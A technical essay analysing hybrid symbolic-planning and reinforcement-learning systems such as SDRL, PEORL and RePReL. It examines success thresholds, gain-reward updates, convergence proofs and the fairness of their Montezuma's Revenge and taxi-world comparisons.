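A success ratio of 0.9 sounds high, but a plan has to get through all its steps. If seven steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds 0.9⁷ = 0.48, or about 48 per cent, of the time. Longer plans are much worse:

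| Success rate of each step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 3% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption when each step was measured in isolation. If seven steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all seven would succeed together only 30 per cent of the time if their failures never coincided, and 90 per cent of the time if they always did. Multiplying is safer when each rate comes from attempts that followed the previous step of the same plan, because the rate then reflects how that step left the avatar.

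For a seven-step plan to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step must succeed about 98.5 per cent of the time, so the threshold of 0.9 can't guarantee a reliable plan. The threshold is better understood as a test of whether a subtask is learnable enough for its rewards to be worth considering. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the seven sub-policies in the final plan reached 100 per cent.

Raising the threshold would help with long plans, but 100 episodes are too few to measure such high success rates reliably. A policy with a true rate of 97 per cent has roughly a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record over 100 attempts, and seven such policies would all succeed only 81 per cent of the time. Even at the existing threshold, a policy with a true rate of 87 per cent would pass any one check nearly a quarter of the time. A stricter threshold would require measuring success over more episodes,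 training for longer, and tolerating a mediocre policy when the plan has no alternative to that step.

Letting the agent retry a failed step can raise the plan's chance of success more than a small improvement in the policy. If each attempt works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent succeeds within two attempts 99 per cent of the time. This only helps when the agent can try again after failing, which may not be possible after a fall from a ladder.

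### How training fails

A faulty detector can give a sub-policy a perfect success ratio even when it doesn't complete its subtask. If F reports the end state too early, the attempt stops, the network receives its bonus and the success ratio rises. The next subtask then starts from the wrong state and keeps failing. *VoLo* (2026), which covers robot manipulation, calls this error "false complete". Its evaluation identifies the error by comparing the vision-language model's output with a hand-written check on the true state of the objects.

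If F misses the end state instead, the avatar receives no reward for reaching it. The ratio stays near zero, as it would if the subtask were too hard, and the quickest way to tell which problem has occurred is to watch a few attempts. Errors about preconditions also vary in their effects. Merler and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting a precondition left the planner in a dead end, while wrongly accepting one made the agent attempt the same impossible action repeatedly.

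When a subtask is too hard, the detector works but the avatar rarely reaches the end state. Often the route is too long for random moves to find the bonus, which is the sparse-reward problem on a smaller scale. The person writing the rules can add a stop along the way. Chester and colleagues also set a time limit for each step. When it runs out, the agent abandons the whole plan and chooses a new goal, so it doesn't get stuck on a step it can't do.

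A policy can also forget what it has learned, so that its success ratio climbs and then collapses. This happened to SDRL's policy for the route from the lower right ladder to the spot left of the skull. Lyu and colleagues blame the instability of deep Q-networks, whose targets depend on their own changing estimates. The success ratio also lags behind changes in performance. A policy with a perfect record needs 11 failures to drop below 0.9, and one that has failed 100 times in a row needs 90 successes to get back to 0.9. Saving a copy of the network when it first passes the threshold would be an easy precaution, although Lyu and colleagues don't mention one.

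The hardest failure to spot is a sub-policy that reaches its end state but leaves the agent in a bad position. Suppose the rules for a fighting game record whether the monster is dead but not the agent's health. A policy that wins with one point of health left meets every symbolic condition and earns the full bonus, but the next step fails as soon as the agent is hit. Both steps may have excellent success ratios when they start from fresh positions, and the problem appears only when one follows the other. Something similar could happen in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the skull moves but no fluent records its position.

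One fix is to add the missing fluent, but health has many values, and each one that matters adds symbolic states and possibly subtasks. Liu and colleagues instead include what the next step requires in the reward. Their robot has to push a plate to the edge of a table because the plate is too wide to pick up from the middle of the table. The reward depends on whether the plate reaches its goal and whether the gripper could then grasp it, with a penalty if the plate falls off.

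The system also chooses each goal with the next action in mind. It scores each candidate goal by the fraction of earlier attempts in which the object ended up where the next action would have been possible. For example, if the arm could have grasped the cup after nine out of ten attempts, the goal scores 0.9. The system then picks the goal with the highest score.

The written rules account for the remaining uncertainty. A push leaves the plate `Around` its goal, but grasping it requires an exact position, `AtPose`. Only an `Observe` action changes `Around` to `AtPose`, so the planner has to make the robot look at the table before the grasp. The robot then adjusts its movement to what it sees. Even so, Liu and colleagues had a lower success rate in execution than in planning, which they think may come from remaining differences between the predicted and actual positions.

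### Separate or joint training

SDRL trains the steps of its plan separately. Each sub-policy has its own memory and learns only from attempts at its own subtask. This makes failures easier to trace and skills easier to reuse. In the experiment, the climb from the lower right ladder to the middle platform was among the first subtasks SDRL learned, although it comes sixth in the final plan.

The sub-policies' training is only partly separate, because a subtask often starts where the previous sub-policy stopped. A later sub-policy can therefore adapt to the behavior of an earlier one. The earlier sub-policy isn't trained to help the later one, because it receives the same bonus whether or not the next subtask succeeds.

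Sharing experience is one way to make the policies less separate. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each action has its own policy and reward, but all the policies learn from a common pool of moves. The lifting policy therefore trains on situations that the reaching and moving policies produced, which should prepare it for the states they leave behind. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 98.9 per cent for reaching, 99.7 for lifting, 97.4 for moving and 97.2 for the whole stacking task.

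Those three rates multiply to 96.0 per cent, so the full task succeeded slightly more often than it would if the steps were independent, even before counting the final placement. This is probably because the system chooses each action from the current state, so it can reach for a block again if the gripper drops it. But the two sets of figures may come from different test conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

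Chester and colleagues share the network as well. A single controller receives the current image and the step it should carry out. It can learn a common skill, such as steering, once and use it in every step. But training on one step may damage its performance on another, which can't happen with separate networks.

A stronger form of joint training, used by the newer system SCALAR, rewards the earlier step for what happens later. Winning a fight with one point of health left would then score badly, even without a fluent for health. But a policy tuned to one next step may be less useful in another plan, and it is harder to tell which step caused a failure in the chain.

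### RePReL

SDRL's networks take the whole screen as input for every subtask. *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) gives each policy only the facts that its step depends on. In its taxi world, a planner breaks "transport passengers 1 and 2" into picking up and dropping off each passenger in turn. While the taxi is collecting the first passenger, the policy is given no information about the second passenger or anyone's destination, because neither matters for that step.

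A person specifies what matters in *D-FOCI statements* (dynamic first-order conditional influence statements). One of them looks like this:

```
pickup(P): {taxi-at(L1), at(P,L)} --(+1)--> in-taxi(P)
```

To find which facts about the state the policy needs, the method starts from the reward and traces what influences it. For the pickup of passenger P, the reward depends on `in-taxi(P)`. Only the taxi's location and P's location influence whether P is in the taxi one time step later, so the method adds those two locations. Tracing further adds no new facts about the state, because the taxi's next location depends on its present location and the direction of travel.

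A policy for one step can have far fewer states to deal with than a policy for the whole task. In a 5 × 5 grid with three passengers and four locations that serve as both pick-up points and destinations, where the taxi carries one passenger at a time, the full state has about two million combinations. The pickup policy needs only the taxi's position (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (4) and whether the passenger is aboard (2), which makes 200 combinations. The same policy works for every passenger because the statement refers to a general passenger P.

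Leaving facts out is safe only if they make no difference. Kokel and colleagues treat two states as one if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. They prove that if the D-FOCI statements are true of the environment and the tracing goes far enough, the best policy for the step can ignore the remaining facts without doing any worse. The guarantee covers only individual steps, so the whole sequence may still be worse than the best possible behaviour.

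Kokel and colleagues compared RePReL with the sequential version of Illanes and colleagues' method and with hierarchical learning without a planner. In a small office world, RePReL learned to deliver mail optimally in under 10,000 moves, while the other two still hadn't learned to do so after 30,000. In the taxi world, policies trained on one passenger handled two and then three without further learning.

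RePReL learned faster even though it got less training from each move. It updated only the policy in use, while the method of Illanes and colleagues updated all of its policies. But RePReL also had human knowledge that the other methods lacked, and fewer policies to train (two in the office, against seven), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding irrelevant facts.

These experiments stored their values in tables. *Deep RePReL* (Kokel, 2021) replaced the tables with deep networks. In two worlds made up of objects and relations, it reported better learning and transfer than a single network trained on the whole task. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) continues this work with several agents. Applying this to *Montezuma's Revenge* would be harder, because the system would first need detectors to turn the screen into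 separate facts.

A wrong D-FOCI statement can also hurt a policy's performance. If the D-FOCI statements and the causal rules for the fighting game both omit health, the fighting policy's input won't include the agent's remaining health. Joint training could still penalise the policy for finishing the fight nearly dead, but the policy would have no input that indicates when to retreat.

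## Choosing and improving the plan from learned rewards

After the controller has practised the steps of a plan, SDRL's meta-controller uses the extrinsic reward to evaluate the plan. It can't use the intrinsic rewards for this because every completed subtask earns the same bonus.

### The extrinsic reward

For a subtask `g` that starts in symbolic state `s`, Lyu and colleagues define the extrinsic reward like this:

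```
r_e(s, g) = −ψ         if the success ratio is below 0.9
r_e(s, g) = r(s, g)    if the success ratio is 0.9 or higher
```

Here `ψ` is a large penalty, and `r(s, g)` is the discounted total of environment rewards received while the sub-policy runs. The resulting number therefore reflects both whether the network can do the step and how much reward the step brings.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, `ψ` is 100, and Lyu and colleagues set `r(s, g)` to −10 for reliable subtasks to encourage shorter plans. Taken literally, this leaves out the 100 points for the key and the 300 for the door, so the rewards would not lead the planner to pursue either. The −10 is presumably added to those points, or applies only to subtasks that earn none.

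The penalty discourages unreliable subtasks but doesn't forbid them. If such a subtask were the only way to reach the door, a plan that loses 100 points on it could still gain overall from the 300 points at the end.

Every subtask also gets the penalty at first, because no network is reliable before training. Lyu and colleagues call a subtask unlearnable if its success ratio can't stay above 0.9 after training, but they don't say how many attempts it should get. If the planner drops subtasks too early, it can't distinguish those that are slow to learn from those that are impossible.

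### Two running estimates

The meta-controller turns these scores into values using *R-learning* (Schwartz, 1993). R-learning is designed to maximize the average reward per step, whereas most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. It estimates that average, written ρ, alongside a value R, which measures how good an action is relative to the average. There is normally one ρ for a whole policy, but PEORL and SDRL keep a separate ρ for every symbolic state and subtask, and call it the *gain reward*.

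Write `s'` for the symbolic state in which the subtask ends, and `V(s)` for the highest R of any subtask available in `s`. After each attempt, the two estimates move part of the way towards these targets:

```
R(s, g)  →  r_e − ρ(s, g) + V(s')
ρ(s, g)  →  r_e + V(s') − V(s)
```

The learning rates α and β determine how far each update moves R and ρ, respectively. Suppose the last subtask of a plan earns 10, all values start at 0, and both rates are 0.5. Nothing follows the subtask, so `V(s')` is 0. After one update, R and ρ are both 5, and they stay there because each now equals its target. If α were larger than β, more of the 10 would end up in R and less in ρ. Because a gain reward depends partly on the learning rates, a single one is a poor guide to what a subtask is worth.

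Lyu and colleagues print the first update with `V(s)`, the value of the current state, instead of `V(s')`, the value of the next state. The PEORL paper by Yang and colleagues uses `V(s')`, and SDRL's own proof depends on it. Even in the one-step example, the printed version makes R keep climbing (5, 7.5, 10, 13.1, 17.2), while ρ drops below zero at the fifth update. The working program presumably used `V(s')`.

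### A better plan than the last one

The *quality* of a plan is the sum of the gain rewards along it. The planner can compute this sum because each subtask's gain reward enters the action description as a fact, and a causal law adds it to a running total whenever the plan uses that subtask. SDRL's goal is a single inequality requiring the new plan's quality to be greater than the last plan's.

The optimistic default for untried subtasks can lead the planner to look beyond the first plan that works. In the general description, this default is a very large number, but the laws for *Montezuma's Revenge* set it to only 10. Any positive default is enough to make the planner add an untried step to the end of a plan, because it raises the total, but a small one may not be enough for a detour. If an untried step lies beyond two known steps with gain rewards of −10 each, the whole detour adds −10,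 and the planner can stop without trying the step, even if it would have earned 300 points.

The full loop runs as follows:

1. The planner takes the causal laws, the starting state, the current gain rewards and the quality to beat, which is 0 at the outset.
2. The answer set solver looks for a plan that beats it. If there is none, SDRL returns the last plan and stops.
3. The controller takes the plan's subtasks in order and trains the sub-policy for each until it reaches the end state or runs out of moves.
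4. After each attempt, the meta-controller works out the extrinsic reward and updates R and ρ.
5. At the end of the plan, the system adds up the new gain rewards. The result is the new quality to beat.
6. The new gain rewards replace the old ones in the action description, and the loop starts again.

(The printed algorithm calls the solver only with a certain probability. In the remaining episodes, the agent presumably repeats its latest plan, which gives the sub-policies more practice.)

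The quality that a new plan must beat can fall as well as rise. Suppose a plan looks excellent because it contains an untried step, but the step turns out to be unlearnable. The plan's quality drops, which lowers the threshold for the next plan. The planner can then return to its previous plan, which it couldn't do if new plans had to beat the highest quality ever recorded.

The solver also doesn't have to find the best plan in each round, only one that exceeds the quality threshold. If the solver tries short plans first, the search tends to start with short plans and move on to longer ones, as Yang and colleagues describe for PEORL.

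### Why the totals rank plans correctly

Once learning has settled, ρ equals its own target, so the gain reward of each subtask is `r_e + V(s') − V(s)`. Adding these up along a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ makes every value in the middle appear once with a plus and once with a minus:

```
quality = (sum of r_e along the plan) + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)
```

All plans begin in the same state, so `V(s₀)` is the same for all of them. If `V(sₙ)` is also the same, the highest-quality plan is the one with the highest total reward.

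In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot can go straight to its customer and earn 12 points, or it can stop at a shop first, which loses 4 points but raises the reward for the delivery to 20. The direct plan earns 12 points in total and the shop plan earns 16. Suppose learning has settled on V = 5 at the start, V = 8 at the shop, and V = 0 after the delivery, when the robot has nothing left to do.

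| Plan | Subtask | Reward | V(next) − V(current) | Gain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Start to customer | 12 | 0 − 5 | 7 |
| By the shop | Start to shop | −4 | 8 − 5 | −1 |
| By the shop | Shop to customer | 20 | 0 − 8 | 12 |

The direct plan has a quality of 7 and the plan via the shop has 11. The difference of 4 equals the difference between their total rewards. If learning had settled on V = 3 at the shop, the last two gain rewards would be −6 and 17, but they would still add up to 11.

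Suppose untried subtasks have a default of 100, and the solver first returns the direct plan, whose quality settles at 7. The plan by the shop has two untried steps, so its quality starts at 200 and the robot tries it next. Its quality then falls to 11, but no other plan does better, so the loop stops. A planner that considered only the first step would have chosen the direct route, because 7 is more than −1.

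The cancellation assumes that each subtask ends in the state where the next one starts. If a sub-policy sometimes ends in a different state, its gain reward includes some of that state's value, and the sum is only approximate. A success ratio above 0.9 keeps this error small in most cases.

### Two theorems and their conditions

Lyu and colleagues prove two theorems, both assuming that R-learning converges. The termination theorem is that the loop ends if and only if an optimal plan exists, meaning one with the highest total extrinsic reward. The optimality theorem is that when the loop ends, it returns an optimal plan.

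The proof of termination concerns plans that return to a state they have already visited. Around such a loop, the V terms cancel, so the gain rewards add up to the reward earned in the loop. If that total is positive, the planner can always improve a plan by repeating the loop, so it never finishes. If no loop has a positive total, plan quality has an upper limit and the improvements must end. The first room meets this condition because each step has a negative reward and the avatar can collect the key only once. If the key reappeared every time the avatar left it, stepping away and back would gain 100 points and lose 20, so there would be no best plan.

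In practice, someone also has to set a maximum plan length, because a solver that tries one length after another can't otherwise rule out a better plan. If no loop increases the total reward, a best plan never needs to visit the same symbolic state twice, so ten steps would be enough for the 11 states of the first room.

The optimality proof combines the sum above with the claim that V is zero at the end of every plan because no subtask is available there. That claim holds for the robot after its delivery but not for SDRL in general, because a plan can stop anywhere when no end state is required. For instance, the avatar can leave the key's location, so a plan that stops at the key ends in a state where V can be nonzero.

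This can put plans in the wrong order. In the delivery example, a plan that goes to the shop and stops has a quality of −1 and correctly comes last. But the learning rule could also settle at V = 25 for the shop. Stopping at the shop would then have a quality of 16, while the plan that goes via the shop would still have a quality of 11, even though the robot that stopped would have lost 4 points and delivered nothing. Starting all values at zero makes this result less likely, but the theorem's assumptions don't rule it out. PEORL avoids the problem when its goal allows only one end state, because all plans then end with the same V.

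The proof also uses the settled gain reward of every subtask, including those the agent has never tried, so it holds only if the optimistic default is at least as high as any untried subtask's true gain reward. A default of 10 is hard to justify in a game that gives 300 points for opening a door.

The plan is optimal only among those the rules allow, given the current sub-policies. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) show a similar limit in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*. Their agent moves through four rooms joined by hallways, and its options take it from a room to an adjoining hallway. With only those options, the agent did badly in the long run because its target wasn't in a hallway. With only single moves, it could reach the target but learned slowly, so it did best with both. SDRL's planner can't choose single moves, so its plans can't include a useful place that is missing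 from the rules.

### Whether the learning converges

In the PEORL paper, Yang and colleagues left open whether R-learning with options converges to the best result, and they deferred the theory to future work. Lyu and colleagues assumed convergence, and neither theorem guarantees much without that assumption.

Later work has proved convergence for related methods. Wan and colleagues' method, *inter-option Differential Q-learning*, has a single reward rate for the whole problem and calculates an error after each option:

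```
error = reward − length × rate + V(s') − Q(s, g)
```

`Q(s, g)` corresponds to R, and `length` is the estimated number of moves the option takes. The agent could expect to earn length times rate in that time anyway, so a slow option has to earn more than a fast one. Both the value and the rate change in proportion to the error divided by the estimated length. Without this division, a long option would multiply any mistake in the rate and make learning unstable.

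They prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 under several conditions. The set of options must stay fixed, and the learning rates must shrink in the right way. Every policy must eventually settle into a single group of recurring states, so that the long-run reward doesn't depend on where the agent started. The agent must also keep trying every option in every recurring state, without the frequency of any option falling toward zero.

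SDRL does not meet most of these conditions. Its options change as the networks train, and the extrinsic reward switches from the penalty to the environment's reward when the success ratio reaches 0.9. The planner drops subtasks that score badly, so the agent stops trying them. SDRL also has many gain rewards instead of one shared rate, and its updates don't account for how long a subtask lasts.

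*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers a broader class of problems, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. It also covers learning with options, where the goal is to find the best policy the options allow.

These results guarantee eventual convergence but don't establish how fast it happens. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first rates. They show that after k rounds of updates, the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. Each round updates every combination of state and option, whereas SDRL updates only the subtasks in its current plan. Their analysis of whole options also requires every option to have some chance of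 ending in the state where it began, which a completed SDRL subtask never does. The question that Yang and colleagues left open therefore now has good answers for related methods, but not for the rule that PEORL and SDRL use.

SDRL may not need this rule. The derivation shows that the gain rewards add up to the total extrinsic reward, apart from the two V terms. The meta-controller could instead keep a running average of the extrinsic reward for each subtask and pass these averages to the planner, which could add them to get the total directly. The averages would converge with more samples once the sub-policies had stopped changing, and there would be no V terms to cause trouble at the end of a plan. Yang and colleagues mention earlier robots that learned from execution with a weighted average, and regard that method as less expressive than reinforcement learning. That may be true for more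 complicated problems, but neither they nor Lyu and colleagues compare the two methods.

### When planning alone is enough

Yang and colleagues tested PEORL in a 5 × 5 taxi world against ordinary Q-learning, hierarchical Q-learning with handcrafted options, and a planner that didn't learn. The taxi loses 1 point for each move and 10 for an improper pick-up or drop-off, and earns 20 for a delivery. Actions always have their intended effect.

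The planner did best because the shortest plan was also the most rewarding one, and it used that plan from the first episode. PEORL began with the shortest plans, tried longer ones, and returned to the shortest after about 1,000 episodes. It did better than both learners, partly because its rules prevented improper pick-ups and drop-offs, so it never incurred the penalties for them. But the feedback from learning to planning brought no benefit here, and PEORL lost some reward while exploring.

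In the second version, visiting the bonus square raised the reward for a delivery to 30. The planner and the two other learners missed the bonus. PEORL's action description did contain a hint, a fluent that became true when the taxi visited that square, although no law connected the fluent with a reward. Without the fluent, a taxi that had made the detour and one that hadn't would be in the same symbolic state, and PEORL could not have learned different values for the two.

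The planner did worst in the grid with the door, where its shortest plans ran into the bumpers. It could replan after failing at the door and eventually get through, but it never got better at doing so. Over 1,000 episodes, PEORL learned to avoid bumpers where it could and gradually failed less often. These experiments suggest that learned rewards are worth adding when the rules leave out something that affects which plan is best. In a small, predictable world, the rules may already include everything that affects that choice.

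### A taxi that stops delivering passengers

Lyu and colleagues used another version of the taxi world to test how SDRL works without a fixed goal. The taxi could collect a 10-point coupon once per episode. The agents faced ten tasks in a row, each lasting 2,000 episodes. A delivery earned 50 points in the first task and 5 fewer in each one after that, down to 5 in the tenth.

The researchers compared SDRL with PEORL and with a *successor representation* learner, which predicts which states it will visit later so that it can adapt when rewards change. In the first task, SDRL learned more slowly than either because it wasn't given the goal of delivering the passenger and had to learn that deliveries earned a reward. From the second task on, it was as fast as the others.

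For the first seven tasks, the best plan was to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. SDRL and PEORL both learned this plan, while the third agent only delivered the passenger. From Task 8, when a delivery earned 15 points, the best plan was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger. The rest of the journey must therefore have used up between 15 and 20 points. Only SDRL switched to the new plan. PEORL's goal required a delivery, so it kept delivering the passenger even though the rest of the journey lost more points than the delivery earned.

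Lyu and colleagues conclude that a fixed goal can restrict exploration unnecessarily, and they are right if the measure is total reward. But a taxi company that set those rewards would probably still want its passengers delivered, and PEORL delivered them. SDRL's result is only as good as the reward, whereas PEORL also has a human-written goal as a safeguard. The difference was also built into the experiment, since PEORL couldn't drop the delivery whatever it learned.

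### Plans as instructions

Illanes and colleagues leave the choice of goal to the user. Their system generates a reward function from the goal and uses a plan as instructions for the learner. They ask when maximising that reward is sure to reach the goal, and find two simple cases, provided that some policy can reach the goal for certain:

- If every move has a cost, there is no discount and no bonus for finishing, the best policy reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.
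- If moves cost nothing, the goal earns 1 point and there is a discount, the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest expected moves.

Other combinations can go wrong. Positive rewards along the way may lead the agent to collect them and neglect the goal, as happened with SDRL's coupon. Penalties combined with a discount can also fail. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 point per move forever adds up to a discounted total of only 100 points, so an agent that would have to lose 150 points at once to reach its goal does better by never going there.

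Rewards still affect how the agent follows the plan. In the office world, the planner might put "get coffee" before "get mail", but either order achieves the goal. Illanes and colleagues therefore relax the plan so that each item only has to be collected before it is delivered. This leaves six possible orders, and the agent learns which to use based on its location.

They also prove that if the rules match the environment, the best policy that follows a fixed order can be no better than the best one with a flexible order. That policy, in turn, can be no better than the best one that chooses freely among the same options, or than the best policy overall. But the restrictions make learning faster. On the last of four office tasks, the agent with a flexible plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about 10 moves of the best solution. An agent that chose freely among the options needed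 at least 1,800,000 steps to do as well, but eventually came within 5 moves. Ordinary Q-learning found the best solution after 3,850,000 steps.

The first two agents both started with skills from three earlier tasks, so the comparison between them is fair. Having a plan sped up learning by a factor of about 25, but the agent without a plan ended up slightly better.

A plan can also go out of date while the agent is following it. To handle this, Illanes and colleagues work backwards from the goal to find what must be true for each remaining part of the plan to succeed. After each step, the agent continues from the shortest remaining part that would still work, so it can skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat some whose effects have been undone. In the Minecraft-like world, where the agent easily undoes its own work, this made the flexible plan much better, but it still didn't lead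 to high-quality policies.

### Learning which goal to set

| System | Where the goal comes from | What rewards decide |
|---|---|---|
| Illanes and colleagues | The user states it | The order of steps and how to carry them out |
| PEORL | A person fixes the end state | Which plan to use to get there |
| SDRL | Any plan of higher quality will do | Which end state to aim for and how to get there |
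| SAGE | A network proposes an end state | Which end state to aim for and how to carry out the steps |

SAGE, the three-level system of Chester and colleagues, also uses rewards to choose the goal, but its meta-controller specifies a goal state, such as "passenger delivered and taxi in the top left corner". SDRL's meta-controller can only set a number that the next plan must beat. A specific goal state is easier to check before the agent acts. If the planner can't find a plan to reach it, SAGE penalises the meta-controller immediately, without waiting for the sub-policies to try and fail.

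Chester and colleagues point out that SDRL's loop works only if every plan starts from the same state and the episode ends when the plan does. Otherwise, the agent can't use a plan made for one state to judge a plan made for another, and it can't go back to its last plan when the solver finds nothing better. To run SDRL in a taxi world where new passengers keep appearing, they had to store a separate plan for each symbolic state. The smallest version of that world had 525 such states, but the larger ones had more than a trillion, so they couldn't test SDRL on those.

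In the small version, passengers always appeared near one corner and wanted to go to the opposite one. A scripted planner delivered each passenger and then waited where it was. SDRL learned quickly, partly because it received its input as a table, while most of the other systems had to use images. However, it couldn't reliably beat the script. Chester and colleagues attribute this to its planner, which can't plan for passengers who haven't appeared yet. SAGE learned to return to the pickup corner after each delivery, although its rules contained nothing about where passengers were likely to appear.

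## Testing the finished system

Lyu and colleagues tested SDRL on screen images only in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They ran it ten times and compared it with the hierarchical deep Q-network (hDQN), the earlier system whose controller design SDRL follows. SDRL first put together a plan for fetching the key, worth 100 points, after about 0.5 million samples. At about 1.5 million samples, it settled on the plan that earns the full 400 points. hDQN still couldn't reliably reach 400 points at about 2.5 million samples, and its scores varied more between runs.

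### The fate of the 13 subtasks

The final plan used seven of the 13 subtasks, and the sub-policies for all seven reached a success ratio of 100 per cent.

| No. | Subtask | Has the key? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle platform to lower right ladder | No | In the final plan |
| 2 | Lower right ladder to lower left ladder | No | In the final plan |
| 3 | Lower left ladder to key | No | In the final plan, earns 100 points |
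| 4 | Key to lower left ladder | Yes | In the final plan |
| 5 | Lower left ladder to lower right ladder | Either | In the final plan |
| 6 | Lower right ladder to middle platform | Either | In the final plan |
| 7 | Middle platform to right door | Yes | In the final plan, earns 300 points |
| 8 | Lower right ladder to left of skull | Either | Reached 90 per cent, then fell to zero |
| 9 | Left of skull to key | Either | Learned but not used |
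| 10 | Middle platform to right door | No | Learned but not used |
| 11 | Lower right ladder to key | Either | Never learned |
| 12 | Key to lower right ladder | Yes | Never learned |
| 13 | Lower right ladder to right door | Yes | Never learned |

The paper's table and text are slightly inconsistent about subtasks 8 to 10. Lyu and colleagues tick subtask 8 as learned in the table despite its collapse, so "learned" seems to mean that a network passed the threshold at some point. SDRL learned ten subtasks in that sense, but it could do at most nine of them at the end.

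They first write that the planner dropped subtasks 8 to 13 because poor training performance led to bad extrinsic rewards. That can't be right for subtasks 9 and 10, which the networks did learn. A few lines later they give a better reason, which is that neither contributes to the best plan. Subtask 10 leads to a locked door. It is less obvious why subtask 9 doesn't help, since it ends at the key and should earn the same 100 points as subtask 3 (although the text gives points only for subtasks 3 and 7). But only subtask 8 takes the avatar to where subtask 9 starts, so when subtask 8 collapsed, the planner had no way to use subtask 9.

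The paper also gives a single account of the subtasks for all ten runs. If subtask 8 had remained reliable in some of them, SDRL could just as well have finished with the route past the skull, so it would be useful to know in how many runs the subtask collapsed.

### What hDQN had to work with

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced hDQN and tested it in the same room. They too wrote a custom object detector. hDQN's meta-controller takes the screen as input and picks an object, such as a ladder or the key. Its controller receives the last four frames and a mask showing where that object is, and gets a reward when the avatar reaches the object. hDQN has no causal rules, so the meta-controller has to learn from the game's points which object to pick next.

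hDQN was trained in two phases. For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picked objects at random while the controller practised reaching them. The two then trained together, and after another 2 million steps hDQN consistently reached high scores of around 400 points. By its designers' account, hDQN therefore needed about 4.3 million steps. SDRL needed 1.5 million samples, or roughly a third as many if a step and a sample are the same unit.

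Lyu and colleagues don't state whether their 2.5 million samples for hDQN include the practice phase. If they do, the comparison ended when hDQN had barely begun to learn which objects to pick, too early to expect it to reach 400 points reliably. If they don't, hDQN did worse than its designers had reported, so the two versions may not have been the same.

The networks may have differed as well. The original hDQN used neither double Q-learning nor SDRL's way of sampling its replay memory, and Lyu and colleagues don't say whether they added either one. They attribute SDRL's steadier results partly to its easier subtasks. This is plausible, but that advantage would come from how they defined the subtasks and wouldn't require a planner.

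| What people supplied | SDRL | hDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for objects on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Things to aim for | Six places | Objects from the detector |
| Reward for getting there | Yes | Yes |
| Where each subtask starts | Yes | No |
| Which places connect | 12 one-way links | No |
| Whether the avatar has the key | A fluent | Only what the screen shows |
| Causal laws | Nine | None |

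So hDQN was a much fairer comparison than a plain DQN, which has none of these things. SDRL was still given considerably more help than hDQN, and only the last row of the table is about causal laws.

hDQN could also do something that SDRL never learned. Kulkarni and colleagues show a sample run in which the avatar heads straight for the key and dies on the skull. On its next life it goes to the lower right ladder, then to the key, then to the door. Going from that ladder to the key in one step is SDRL's subtask 11, which Lyu and colleagues found too difficult to learn.

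hDQN's longer training may explain this. Another possible reason is that hDQN uses one network for every object, so practice at reaching the key from nearby can help from further away, whereas SDRL gave subtask 11 its own network, which had to start from the ladder every time. In either case, the subtask was too difficult for one training method with one budget.

### How much of the plan was in the list

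The list of subtasks already determines much of the final plan. Without the subtasks that failed and subtask 9, which the avatar could no longer start, eight remain: the seven in the final plan and the useless trip to the locked door. Once the avatar has the key, exactly one of these eight is available at each place, so the last four steps of the plan require no decisions. Before that, the avatar has two options at each of three places.

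An agent that chose subtasks at random would do surprisingly well with this list. Let `p` be its chance of eventually getting the key from the lower right ladder. From there it goes to the lower left ladder or up to the platform, with equal probability. At the lower left ladder, it fetches the key half the time and otherwise comes back, so its chance is ½ + ½p. On the platform, it comes back half the time and otherwise goes to the locked door, where the attempt ends because no subtask starts there. Its chance from the platform is therefore ½p.

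```
p = ½(½ + ½p) + ½(½p) = ¼ + ½p
p = ½
```

The avatar starts on the platform, where its chance is half of `p`, so with reliable sub-policies, random choice would open the door in 25 per cent of attempts. A planner can raise that to 100 per cent, but an agent with this list hardly needs a planner to discover that the key and the door are worth points.

Three controls would help to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the list:

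- **Equal equipment.** Give hDQN the same detector, the same network upgrades and the same 13 subtasks, and let it learn which to choose. If it catches up with SDRL, the advantage came from the equipment.
- **Random order.** Let an agent choose at random among the subtasks whose starting conditions hold. Any lead that SDRL has over this agent comes from choosing subtasks well, which is the job of the rules and the learned values.
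- **A fixed plan.** Train only the seven subtasks of the final plan, in order, from the beginning. If this took 1.4 million samples, SDRL's search for the plan was almost free. If it took 0.7 million, more than half of SDRL's samples went on the search.

Lyu and colleagues report none of these. Other researchers could probably run them, since the code repository for *SORL*, a later system that discovers its options automatically, points to public code for SDRL.

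My reading of the evidence so far would be too strong if it denied SDRL any saving.

Judging by the published figures, the system probably learned the room from fewer samples than hDQN. It is still unclear how much of that reduction was due to the causal laws.

### Higher scores without causal rules

The first room is a small part of the game. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, lists 2,745.4 points for a 2017 method that rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar kinds of states, and 2,500 for GDI-H3. Lyu calls hDQN the state of the art in his 2019 report. That may have been fair among hierarchical methods, but the 2017 method had already scored higher.

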